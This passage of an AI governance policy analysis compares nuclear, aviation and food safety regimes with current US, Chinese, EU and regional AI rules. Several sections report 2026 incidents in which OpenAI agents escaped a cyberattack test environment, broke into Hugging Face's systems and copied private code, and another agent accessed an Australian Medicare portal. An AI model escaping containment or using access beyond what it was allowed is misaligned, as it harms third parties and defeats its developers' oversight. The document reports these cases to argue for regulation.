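Governments took just over half of those ten and a half years to begin preparing the treaty. The drafting was fairly quick. According to Jankowitsch and Flakus in *International convention on nuclear safety*, a group of experts first met in May 1992 and approved a draft at its seventh meeting, which ended in February 1994.

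Concern about sovereignty was a major cause of the delay. In *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991), the GAO, which audits the American government for Congress, found that compliance with international safety standards was still voluntary five years after Chernobyl. It reported that the United States and some other countries saw mandatory standards as an infringement of national sovereignty.

Representatives of 24 IAEA member states gave their views while the treaty was being prepared. Those from 21 countries, most of which had nuclear power plants, opposed international enforcement. Those from the other three, which had no nuclear power plants but had neighbours that did, wanted binding technical standards and an international regulator.

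Governments followed the majority in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), reaffirming that responsibility rests with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. Each state must have safety rules, a licensing system and a regulator separate from any body promoting nuclear power. It must also ensure that "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety lies with the licence holder. States report to one another at meetings, now held every three years, and can question each other's reports. The convention had 90 parties when the IAEA's *International legal instruments corroborate liability safety regimes* appeared, but it still gives the agency no power to make rules or verify compliance.

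Hibbs gives two reasons why governments have resisted a stronger system. A binding minimum might be hard to raise later, and an international regulator might blur the principle that each state is responsible for the plants under its jurisdiction. The second reason resembles the local-first argument's claim about responsibility.

The nuclear case therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. National regulators did most of the enforcement and other countries learned from them, but international standards had existed almost since the first commercial plants opened. A binding commitment to follow common principles came late.

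Some influence also ran from the global level down to nations and regions. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995) recommended the treaty to the Senate partly because it would encourage governments with older Soviet-designed reactors to support their new national regulators. The European Union adopted its own binding directive on nuclear safety in 2009, 15 years after the global treaty.

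### Aviation

The Wright brothers first flew a powered aircraft in 1903. Seven years later, European governments met in Paris to discuss rules for aircraft that crossed borders, but they couldn't agree. They agreed on the Paris Convention in October 1919, two months after daily passenger flights began between London and Paris. Under the convention, an aircraft on an international flight needed a certificate of airworthiness and its pilot needed a certificate of competence. The country that had registered the aircraft issued or approved both.

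Britain had introduced its own rules for civil aircraft only that spring, so national and international rules developed at almost the same time. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, and Congress passed no federal air safety law until 1926.

The Chicago Convention of 1944 replaced the Paris Convention and led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Second World War had greatly improved long-range aircraft, and governments wanted common rules for the traffic they expected afterwards. The convention was not a response to any single crash.

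*AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion to Blomquist and colleagues. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, writes that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single global framework and contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. But many countries already shared rules under the earlier Paris Convention, and national authorities kept most of their power after the 1944 convention that created ICAO. They still license pilots and certify aircraft, and a government that can't follow an ICAO standard may notify the organisation that its own rules differ.

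Blomquist and colleagues say that aviation safety developed from local and national concerns about particular airlines. For both aviation and food, they cite W. Curtiss Priest's book *Risks, Concerns, and Social Legislation*. Their account fits the history of safety inspections better than the history of safety rules. In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island. Two years later, American officials began assessing whether foreign governments properly supervised the airlines that flew to the United States. ICAO introduced compulsory audits of its members in 1999, 55 years after the Chicago Convention.

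*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends aviation and shipping as models for AI because they combine common standards with continuous oversight. Aviation had common standards decades before it had matching international oversight.

International rules came early in aviation because an aeroplane can carry a danger into another country on its first flight, whereas a nuclear plant stays where it is built. An AI model offered online is like the aeroplane, because people in many countries may use it on the day of its release. But a government can check an aircraft's papers at the airport, while an AI agent can reach a foreign computer without passing a checkpoint.

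### Food

In 1858 a sweet seller in Bradford, in northern England, sold peppermints that accidentally contained arsenic, and about 20 people died. Parliament passed a general law against food adulteration in 1860, but it allowed local authorities to appoint food analysts without requiring them to, and few did. Britain had local institutions that could make a start, but most of them did very little until Parliament gave them firmer duties in 1875.

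About a century after the first law, the United Nations agencies for food and health set up a global body, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which held its first session in 1963. It writes voluntary standards to protect consumers and make trade easier. Those standards gained legal weight in 1995, when members of the new World Trade Organization agreed that national food rules conforming to Codex would count as compatible with their trade commitments.

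Europe's rapid alert system for food dates from 1979. A country that finds a dangerous product informs the others so they can take it off their shelves too. As with nuclear power, the regional arrangement came after the global one.

The European Union strengthened its food law after BSE, or mad cow disease. British scientists identified the disease in 1986, and in 1996 the British government announced that it had probably caused a fatal brain disease in people. The EU banned exports of British beef within days. In 2002 it set up a food safety authority and adopted a general food law, which makes food businesses responsible for the safety of what they sell and national authorities responsible for enforcing the rules.

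Britain's response to BSE also shows that local measures do not always reduce risk elsewhere. Cattle caught the disease from feed containing meat and bone meal made from the remains of other animals. Britain banned such feed for its own cattle in 1988, but British firms kept exporting the meal. A government could similarly ban an unsafe AI product at home while its developers continued to sell it abroad.

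A later scandal shows how much faster an international body can act once it exists. In 2008, milk powder containing the industrial chemical melamine made about 300,000 babies ill in China. The Codex commission adopted international limits for melamine in food in 2010, though national authorities still had to enforce them.

### How much time AI allows

In 2024 people mostly used leading AI models to answer questions and help write code, one request at a time. In March 2025 Blomquist and colleagues wrote that rapid, borderless risks might come later. In July 2026 a group of AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems without human direction.

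Regulators in the three older fields usually had years to learn from an accident. Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima Chernobyl and UN Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms* quotes John Ahearne, a former head of the NRC, recalling that after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl it took several years of analysis to work out what could have prevented them. The delay mattered less because reactors run for decades, so an inspector could still apply a lesson learned in 1985 to a plant that had opened in 1975. An AI developer may have replaced a model before investigators finish their report on it.

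A rough calculation shows the difference in scale. Suppose the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubled once a year, which is slower than most estimates for the period since 2024. In the eight years between Chernobyl and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, it would grow by a factor of

2⁸ = 256

Growth may not continue so steadily, and an agent that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous. But an AI treaty that took eight years to negotiate would probably cover systems that developers no longer used.

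### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had disabled certain safeguards and tried to isolate the models from the internet. The models got out of the test environment, entered Hugging Face's systems and copied some private code. OpenAI described this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

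*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the main dates. OpenAI's technical report adds the earlier warning signs, and *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (Geo News, 2026) adds Hugging Face's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents at OpenAI communicate with one another in an unexpected way |
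| Early July | Agents cause an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

The intrusion ended six days before OpenAI detected anything suspicious, so even a regulator with full legal powers would have been too late to stop it, and no parliament could have passed a law in time. Only safeguards already working on 11 July could have prevented the harm.

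The case is less informative about whether a national government could have written the necessary rules. Both companies are American, so the United States could have required secure test environments, and that rule would have covered the whole incident. But the agents might as easily have chosen a target abroad, as another OpenAI agent did a few weeks earlier when it chose one in Australia.

There was also more warning than the dates in July suggest. Something had gone wrong inside OpenAI by May, and an inspector with access to the company's records might have recognised the danger in the two months before the intrusion. A national government can use such warnings only if the developer has to report them or let inspectors look for them.

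After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, demanded that OpenAI release complete records so independent researchers could investigate. He also challenged OpenAI to commit 100 million dollars' worth of computing resources to help the Hugging Face community improve its defences, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*. OpenAI carried out its own review with outside advisers, and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the work. The company published its technical report on 26 August and promised tighter network restrictions and better monitoring. It had accepted responsibility for causing the harm but still controlled much of the evidence about how it happened.

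### Are national rules faster?

People who favour a local start can argue that the objection about speed supports their case. If treaties are slow and AI develops quickly, governments have more reason to begin with laws they can pass alone. The American nuclear industry set up a new safety institute nine months after Three Mile Island, while the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect more than ten years after Chernobyl.

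*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also puts national regulation of the most capable AI first among four steps, ahead of an international agency, an agreement on secure chips and a joint project among American allies. Its comparison with nuclear power suggests that this first step could be slow, because countries developed their nuclear regulation gradually over some seventy years.

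Researchers have proposed many regulations that national governments could adopt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals that borrow from nuclear regulation. One would require developers to show that certain risks were below a set threshold. Others cover accident investigation and operators' liability. The review describes this part of the field as "quite optimistic", but the optimism is about how to design regulation, and legislatures may be slow to adopt even a good design.

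Governments can agree on treaties quickly. They agreed on the two nuclear conventions of 1986 within five months of Chernobyl. But a 1963 convention on liability for nuclear damage took 14 years to get the mere five ratifications it needed to take effect. Telling neighbours about an accident is a far smaller burden for a government than accepting liability for one, and in 1986 the public was frightened and angry.

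Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The nuclear record supports this only in part, because governments can still refuse to agree after a crisis. Hibbs recounts that after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, IAEA officials proposed that states commit to hosting safety reviews, but powerful states defeated the idea.

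### Do global rules need national regulators first?

Another reply is that a treaty depends on national regulators to carry it out. A country without inspectors can do little to keep a promise to inspect AI developers. The Venice scientists' plan for safety cases also relied on national authorities.

This is a good reason to build national regulators early, but a weaker one to postpone international talks, because a treaty can require countries to create the regulators it needs, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety does. Suppose national rules take two years to write and a treaty takes eight. Starting both together would finish the treaty in eight years instead of ten, and the national rules would still be ready after two.

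Early talks could also prevent incompatible rules. If one country requires developers to report every escape from a test environment and another requires them to report only damage to outsiders, their regulators can't easily combine the figures. Agreeing on a shared definition is easier before either country legislates, because afterwards one of them would have to amend its law.

Early international talks could produce a weak common standard. American officials opposed mandatory nuclear rules partly because they expected countries to settle on the lowest common denominator. A treaty can set a minimum and let countries require more, but developers may then argue that they should only have to meet the minimum. Separate national rules avoid that problem but leave the most careless country free to do nothing, which matters most for weakest-link goods.

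### Where a local start works

Starting at national or regional level suits harms that people notice early and survive, provided the government has authority over the cause. This approach works better for some AI risks than for others.

| Risk | Time to learn from a first accident | Value of a local start |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medical advice in one language | Usually enough | High, at national level |
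| Failure of AI that controls a power grid shared by several countries | Usually enough, if the damage is limited | High, at regional level |
| Agents that escape from a developer's tests | Days or less | High in the developer's own country, limited elsewhere |
| Help with making a dangerous virus | Perhaps none | High while a few companies control the capability, low once anyone can download it |
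| Permanent loss of control of a model | None | Useful, but unsafe to rely on while global talks wait |

The argument is strong for medical advice and power grids. A regulator can withdraw a faulty product, and other countries may later learn from the case. Countries that share a grid are better placed than a world body to decide who may disconnect a faulty system, and they can start without waiting for countries outside it.

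The government of the developer's country should act first on AI agents that escape, because only it can demand access to the company's internal tests. Other governments can repair weak websites and prepare to respond, which would help against many attacks but wouldn't make the developer more careful.

The argument fails for dangers that leave no chance to learn from an accident. The nuclear industry could improve after Three Mile Island because the accident hurt nobody, and even Chernobyl left governments able to negotiate. If a model permanently escaped human control, or if someone used AI to start a severe pandemic, reforms in the country where the disaster began would come too late for everyone else. Governments would have to agree on at least some precautions before the first accident.

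Governments don't have to begin with the hardest measures. Washington notes that the nuclear emergency procedures governments adopted in 1986 were similar to ones the IAEA had asked experts to recommend some years before Chernobyl. Governments could prepare a comparable text on AI incidents now, stating who must warn whom and how soon, while their legislatures work on national rules for developers.

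## How present laws and institutions divide the work

In the United States, state legislatures have moved faster than Congress. As of December 2026, the main binding rules written for the most capable AI models are state laws, even though an accident with such a model could harm people anywhere.

### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. It must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and protect employees who raise concerns.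 The company decides what its plan contains, and the state doesn't approve or test models. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to 1 million dollars for each violation.

New York and Illinois have followed with laws of their own.

| State | Timing | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days |
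| New York | In force from 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, but reports are due within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year |

The Illinois law will add a check that California's lacks, because an outsider will examine whether a company does what it claims to do.

The duty to report can be narrow. OpenAI has its head office in San Francisco, so California's law applies to it. But under that law, loss of control over a model generally counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agent that opened files on Australia's Medicare portal caused neither. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to tell even California, which is consistent with its description of its disclosures as voluntary. Even if it had reported the breach, the law would not have required anyone to pass the report on to Australia.

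### How a state law protects outsiders

If a company makes its model safer to comply with California's law, people in Ohio and Indonesia benefit too, because they use the same model or face the same risk from it. Anyone can also read the published plans, so a regulator in Jakarta can compare a company's promises with its conduct even without any power over the company.

California has a reason to do too little about AI safety because much of the benefit of its rules goes to people elsewhere. Suppose a rule would cost Californians $20 million and prevent $1 billion in expected harm, spread evenly over the world's population. About 0.5 per cent of the world's people live in California, so their share of the benefit would be about $5 million. A state legislature that counted only benefits to its own residents would reject the rule, even though its total benefit is 50 times its cost. About 4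 per cent of the world's people live in the United States, so if Congress counted only benefits to US residents, it would count about $40 million and accept the same rule.

California acted anyway, perhaps partly because having to write and publish a plan is a small burden for a large company. A rule that delayed a model by six months would be a harder test of a state's willingness to act.

A state's rules can also burden people in other states, who had no vote on them, by delaying a model or raising its price. This is the best argument against letting one state set the standard for the country. It is stronger against rules on products that people in other states want, such as cheap chatbots, than against rules that make a company disclose how it handles a danger to everyone.

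American constitutional law gives states some power to regulate goods produced in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Congress can still override state law on matters of interstate trade.

### Attempts to override the states

Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to limit state AI laws. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (both Broadband Breakfast, 2026) trace most of these attempts.

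| Date | Attempt | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creates a task force to challenge state laws in court and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling on the states' powers |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a light national standard | No statute |
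| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | Two members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would limit state rules for developers | One of them is rewriting it |

None of these has cancelled a state's law on the most capable models. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do so. But pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided the Justice Department's and Elon Musk's company xAI's lawsuits against the 2024 law.

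In June, Kelley (2026) described a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects that three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California's law. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the central subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules for businesses that use AI.

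In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would replace weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Suppose Congress required companies to report incidents within seven days. A full override would replace both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline. A floor would replace only California's, so a company operating in both states would still have to report within 72 hours. Every company operating nationwide would in effect have to follow the strictest state's rule.

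Technology companies therefore gain less from a floor. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, wants one standard for all 50 states and argues that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. That is a reasonable complaint about state AI laws in general, since CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The complaint is less persuasive about laws for the most capable models, because only a few states have one and small companies don't train such models. CCIA's chief economist estimates that a full override would save the federal government about 600 billion dollars by 2035, but about 561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI.

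On 22 November, the National Governors Association suggested dividing responsibility by how far a risk reaches. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, governors of both parties want the federal government to oversee national and international risks and the states to govern how people use AI in fields they already regulate. Fiefia proposes much the same division, with the federal government handling catastrophic risks and the states handling fraud and children's safety. Olson's principle of fiscal equivalence supports this division. For catastrophic risk, present law is nearly the reverse, because the states have binding rules and the federal government has none.

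Overriding state laws before an adequate federal law is in place would remove the only binding rules. Congress may still pass a single law that overrides state laws and sets adequate federal rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

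The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements in the meantime. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems.
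2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the auditors' reports.

The first layer would cover the kind of agent that entered the Medicare portal. But the accord is not legally binding. It sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise, and doesn't specify what auditors must test. If a company ignores its auditor, the accord provides no recourse beyond the company's own board.

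In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The administration has kept the review framework private, and smaller AI companies complained about this in August (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). In September a coalition called for the framework's publication, arguing that Congress needs it to write its own rules and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

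It may be sensible to keep the details of a test secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass. Secrecy is harder to justify for the standard itself, because outsiders who don't know what counts as a failure can't tell whether the reviewers missed a danger or the government decided to accept it.

On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

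### China's central rules

China has no comparable dispute between levels of government. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other central agencies issued national rules for generative AI services. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, it must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Provincial offices handle part of this work under the national rules. Shanghai and Shenzhen have their own AI regulations, mainly to promote the industry.

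A Chinese company therefore has one main set of rules to follow, and a regulator can stop a service before release, which no American official can do under the laws described above. But if the central agencies overlook a danger, a province is unlikely to fill the gap as California did. Much of the assessment process also concerns political content, so a model that passes may still be easy to misuse for a cyberattack.

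The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. People in other countries benefit from the rules when a company uses the same safeguards everywhere, but the rules give Chinese regulators little duty to protect them.

### The European Union's two tiers

European Union (EU) law divides the supervision of AI between regional and national authorities. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, separates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, from the systems that companies build with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office in Brussels to supervise the companies that provide the models. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most other uses of AI.

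One reason for the split is that few people can evaluate the most capable models, and 27 national teams would compete to hire them and then repeat one another's tests. Another is that a fault in a general-purpose model can appear in every member state at once, whereas a hospital or employer that misuses AI usually harms people nearby. The split also fits the EU's principle of subsidiarity, because national authorities already know the local hospitals, banks and police forces.

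In July 2026 EU lawmakers changed this division of work with an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It gives the AI Office sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company, or companies in the same group, make both the model and the system. It also gives the office sole charge of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, on the grounds of their reach and their potential to cause large harms to society.

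| What needs supervision | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that made its model | AI Office |
| AI built into a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |
| A system that another company builds on the model | National authority |
| AI in medical devices and other regulated products | National authority |
| AI used by police, border guards, banks and courts, or to run a power grid | National authority |
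| A hospital or employer that uses another company's AI | National authority |
| AI used by the EU's own institutions | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The rows for regulated products, the police and the power grid are mostly exceptions, which apply even when one company makes both the model and the system.

Suppose a small firm in Lisbon builds a recruitment tool on an American company's model, and the tool rejects qualified women. The Portuguese authority supervises the tool, but if the model is the cause, only the AI Office can make the American company correct it. The two authorities then have to cooperate, and each could wait for the other to act even though the law divides their duties clearly.

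Under the Omnibus, a national authority that suspects a violation involving a system under the AI Office can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it won't. That may be soon enough to deal with a biased chatbot, but it would be too late to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which took the agents three days.

The Omnibus also assigns some of the costs. Providers pay for any outside assessment that a high-risk system under the office's supervision needs. If a company breaks the rules, the office can recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement in that case. These provisions follow the contribution rule, though public budgets still pay for routine supervision.

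Lawmakers have delayed the strictest requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and border control, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons they gave were that technical standards weren't ready and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Governments were supposed to name those authorities by August 2025, but in April 2026 the contact list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* had entries for only 8 of the 27 states, three of them provisional. Other states may have named theirs since.

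This delay weakens one premise of the local-first argument, that countries already have institutions able to act. They had regulators for medicines and banks, but many had to create one for AI or assign the role to an existing body. Comparing them with Brussels is not entirely fair, since the AI Office deals with a few dozen model providers, while national authorities must cover AI in everything from toys to border posts.

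### Enforcement in Brussels

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections and impose a fine, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The two are equal at a turnover of

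15 million ÷ 0.03 = 500 million

Above that, the percentage sets the maximum fine. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million euros, far more than California's maximum of 1 million dollars per violation.

The AI Office first used these powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, including independent evaluations. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

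In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect formal proceedings against both companies, though possibly not until January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent questions and was assessing the replies. By early December it had announced no fine under its new powers over general-purpose models.

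The case would test how far the AI Act applies to research, because the Act exempts some research and the agents escaped while the companies were testing them. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. If it succeeds, a regional regulator will have extended its protection to an activity outside its territory, much as a state law can. It has power over the companies because they want to sell in Europe.

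Staffing may limit what the office can do. It had 145 staff in July, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, as a Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has asked for 38 more people in the 2027 budget. The campaign group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

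The office also depends on what companies tell it. Many of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that they can use to show compliance. Meta has not signed, but the law still applies to it. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which campaigners and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

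Since 2 December the EU has also banned AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement, and the maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Victims can complain to an authority or go straight to court.

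### Guidance in Southeast Asia and Africa

Other regional organisations have mainly given advice. ASEAN issued a guide to AI governance and ethics in 2024 and added one on generative AI in 2025. Both are voluntary. Companies and governments can use them to write their own procedures, but ASEAN can't inspect or fine developers. Binding rules come from its members, such as Vietnam, whose parliament passed an AI law in December 2025.

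ASEAN's members decide by consensus and have given it no executive like the European Commission, so a regional AI regulator would need powers that ASEAN lacks in almost every other field. Its members also have few developers of the most capable models to supervise. They may gain more from shared tests, like those Singapore has organised, of how foreign models handle local languages than from a regional regulator.

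ASEAN's leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up an AI safety network to share knowledge and help members build expertise. The network has no power to enforce anything, and it is unclear whether it has yet done any safety work of its own.

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. It encourages members to write national strategies, invest in skills and data, and manage the risks of AI. It creates no regulator, and the union has no joint body that tests models. A binding agreement could take years. The union's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which covers some of the same problems, took effect only in 2023, once 15 of the 55 members had ratified it.

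As of December 2026, the EU's AI Office is therefore the only one of these regional bodies with legal powers over the developers of the most capable models. Another region would need more than a similar law to copy it. A company will accept costly duties to keep access to a market of 450 million mostly well-off people, but it might leave a poorer region that demanded the same.

### Global bodies without power to compel

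In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel summarises the evidence on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI each year, which can help a country that has no experts of its own. But its reports must not prescribe policies, and its work excludes military uses. It can't demand a company's records or inspect a model, so what it knows about unreleased systems depends on what others disclose.

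The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every UN member a place to discuss such findings. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. Governments can compare their rules there, and countries without AI developers can question those that have them. The chairs' summary of a meeting doesn't bind anyone. The Dialogue could help governments prepare for a treaty, such as one on warning other states about AI incidents, but they would have to negotiate it separately.

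The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on testing. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with nine countries and the EU as members, and took its present name in December 2025. The members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but China was not a founder.

The network's members have tested AI agents together in several languages, partly to find out whether laboratories in different countries get the same results. Consistent results matter if governments are to rely on each other's tests. But the network can't make a developer hand over a model or delay a release. Access to models depends on each member's own law or on agreements with companies, and the EU has unusually strong legal powers among the members to demand access.

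China has promoted a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. The EU is seeking global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. According to Uuk, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity in the new American Congress but expects progress to take time.

### Duties and gaps at each level

The four senses of responsibility apply differently at each level. Developers and attackers can cause harm at any level, so the first column of duties below lists who investigates the cause of a harm.

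| Level | Who investigates the cause | Who has a duty to act | Who pays | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State: California and New York | State officials, mainly from companies' own reports | Large developers | Developers for compliance and penalties; taxpayers for enforcement | Developers, to state officials |
| National: United States | The company and its chosen advisers; Congress, if it holds an inquiry | **Empty**: federal commitments are voluntary | Developers, for their own audits | Executives, to their boards and to Congress if it summons them |
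| National: China | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Providers of services to the public | Providers and taxpayers | Providers, to the agencies |
| Regional: European Union | The AI Office or a national authority | Model providers and other companies the AI Act covers | Companies for compliance, fines and some tests; taxpayers for the rest | Companies, to regulators; the Commission, to the European Parliament and courts |
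| Regional: ASEAN and African Union | **Empty** | **Empty** | Members, for measures they choose | **Empty** |
| Global | **Empty** | **Empty**: no treaty sets safety duties for the leading developers | Governments and donors, for research and meetings | **Empty** |

The empty American cell marks the most serious gap, because many of the leading developers are in the United States. A federal duty on developers to secure tests and report escapes would protect people in every country, including those in the regions with three empty cells. ASEAN and the African Union could not impose that duty, since neither has authority over an American laboratory.

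The lack of an international investigator would matter most after an accident involving rival countries. If an AI agent from one country damaged a power grid in another, each government could publish its own account, and no international body would have the right to examine the developer's records.

Every row of the table has an entry in the payment column, but none of these arrangements includes a fund for victims. People harmed by a model would have to sue its developer, perhaps in a foreign court, and would need evidence held by the developer to prove what happened.

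## Does calling AI safety a global good let the leading developers off?

With no treaty and no binding federal law, the leading American developers are careful partly because others expect it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could weaken that pressure. They think it is reasonable to treat safety as the job of the most advanced developers and the states that host them, as people often do, because this gives those few a clear moral reason to act. If all of humanity is responsible for safety, it may be harder to blame anyone in particular for neglecting it.

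### The dilution argument

The paper presents this dilution of responsibility as a risk, not as something that has already happened. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A few companies and states create most of the risk from advanced AI.
2. Calling AI safety a global public good makes it everyone's duty.
3. People feel a duty less strongly, and enforce it less, when everyone shares it.
4. The label therefore weakens the pressure on the few who create most of the risk.

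A sign in an office kitchen that reads "Cleaning up is everyone's responsibility" can have this effect. The colleague who leaves most of the dirty dishes can conclude that he is no more responsible than anyone else.

For now, it is largely true that a few companies and states create most of the risk. Blomquist and colleagues say that most risks may come from a handful of countries, and few companies can train the most capable models. This is less true of harm that depends on how people use AI, such as a hospital's misuse of a diagnostic model. It will also become less true if dangerous capabilities spread through open-weight models, and it would then be more accurate to call safety a widely shared duty.

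### Does a larger group give less?

Economists have tested the effect of group size with public-goods games. Each participant receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a group fund. A token is worth 1 to a participant who keeps it. In the fund, it pays a fixed amount to every member, including those who gave nothing. If it pays 0.30 to each member of a group of four, the giver gets back 0.30 and the group as a whole gets 1.20. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each participant earns more by keeping their own tokens.

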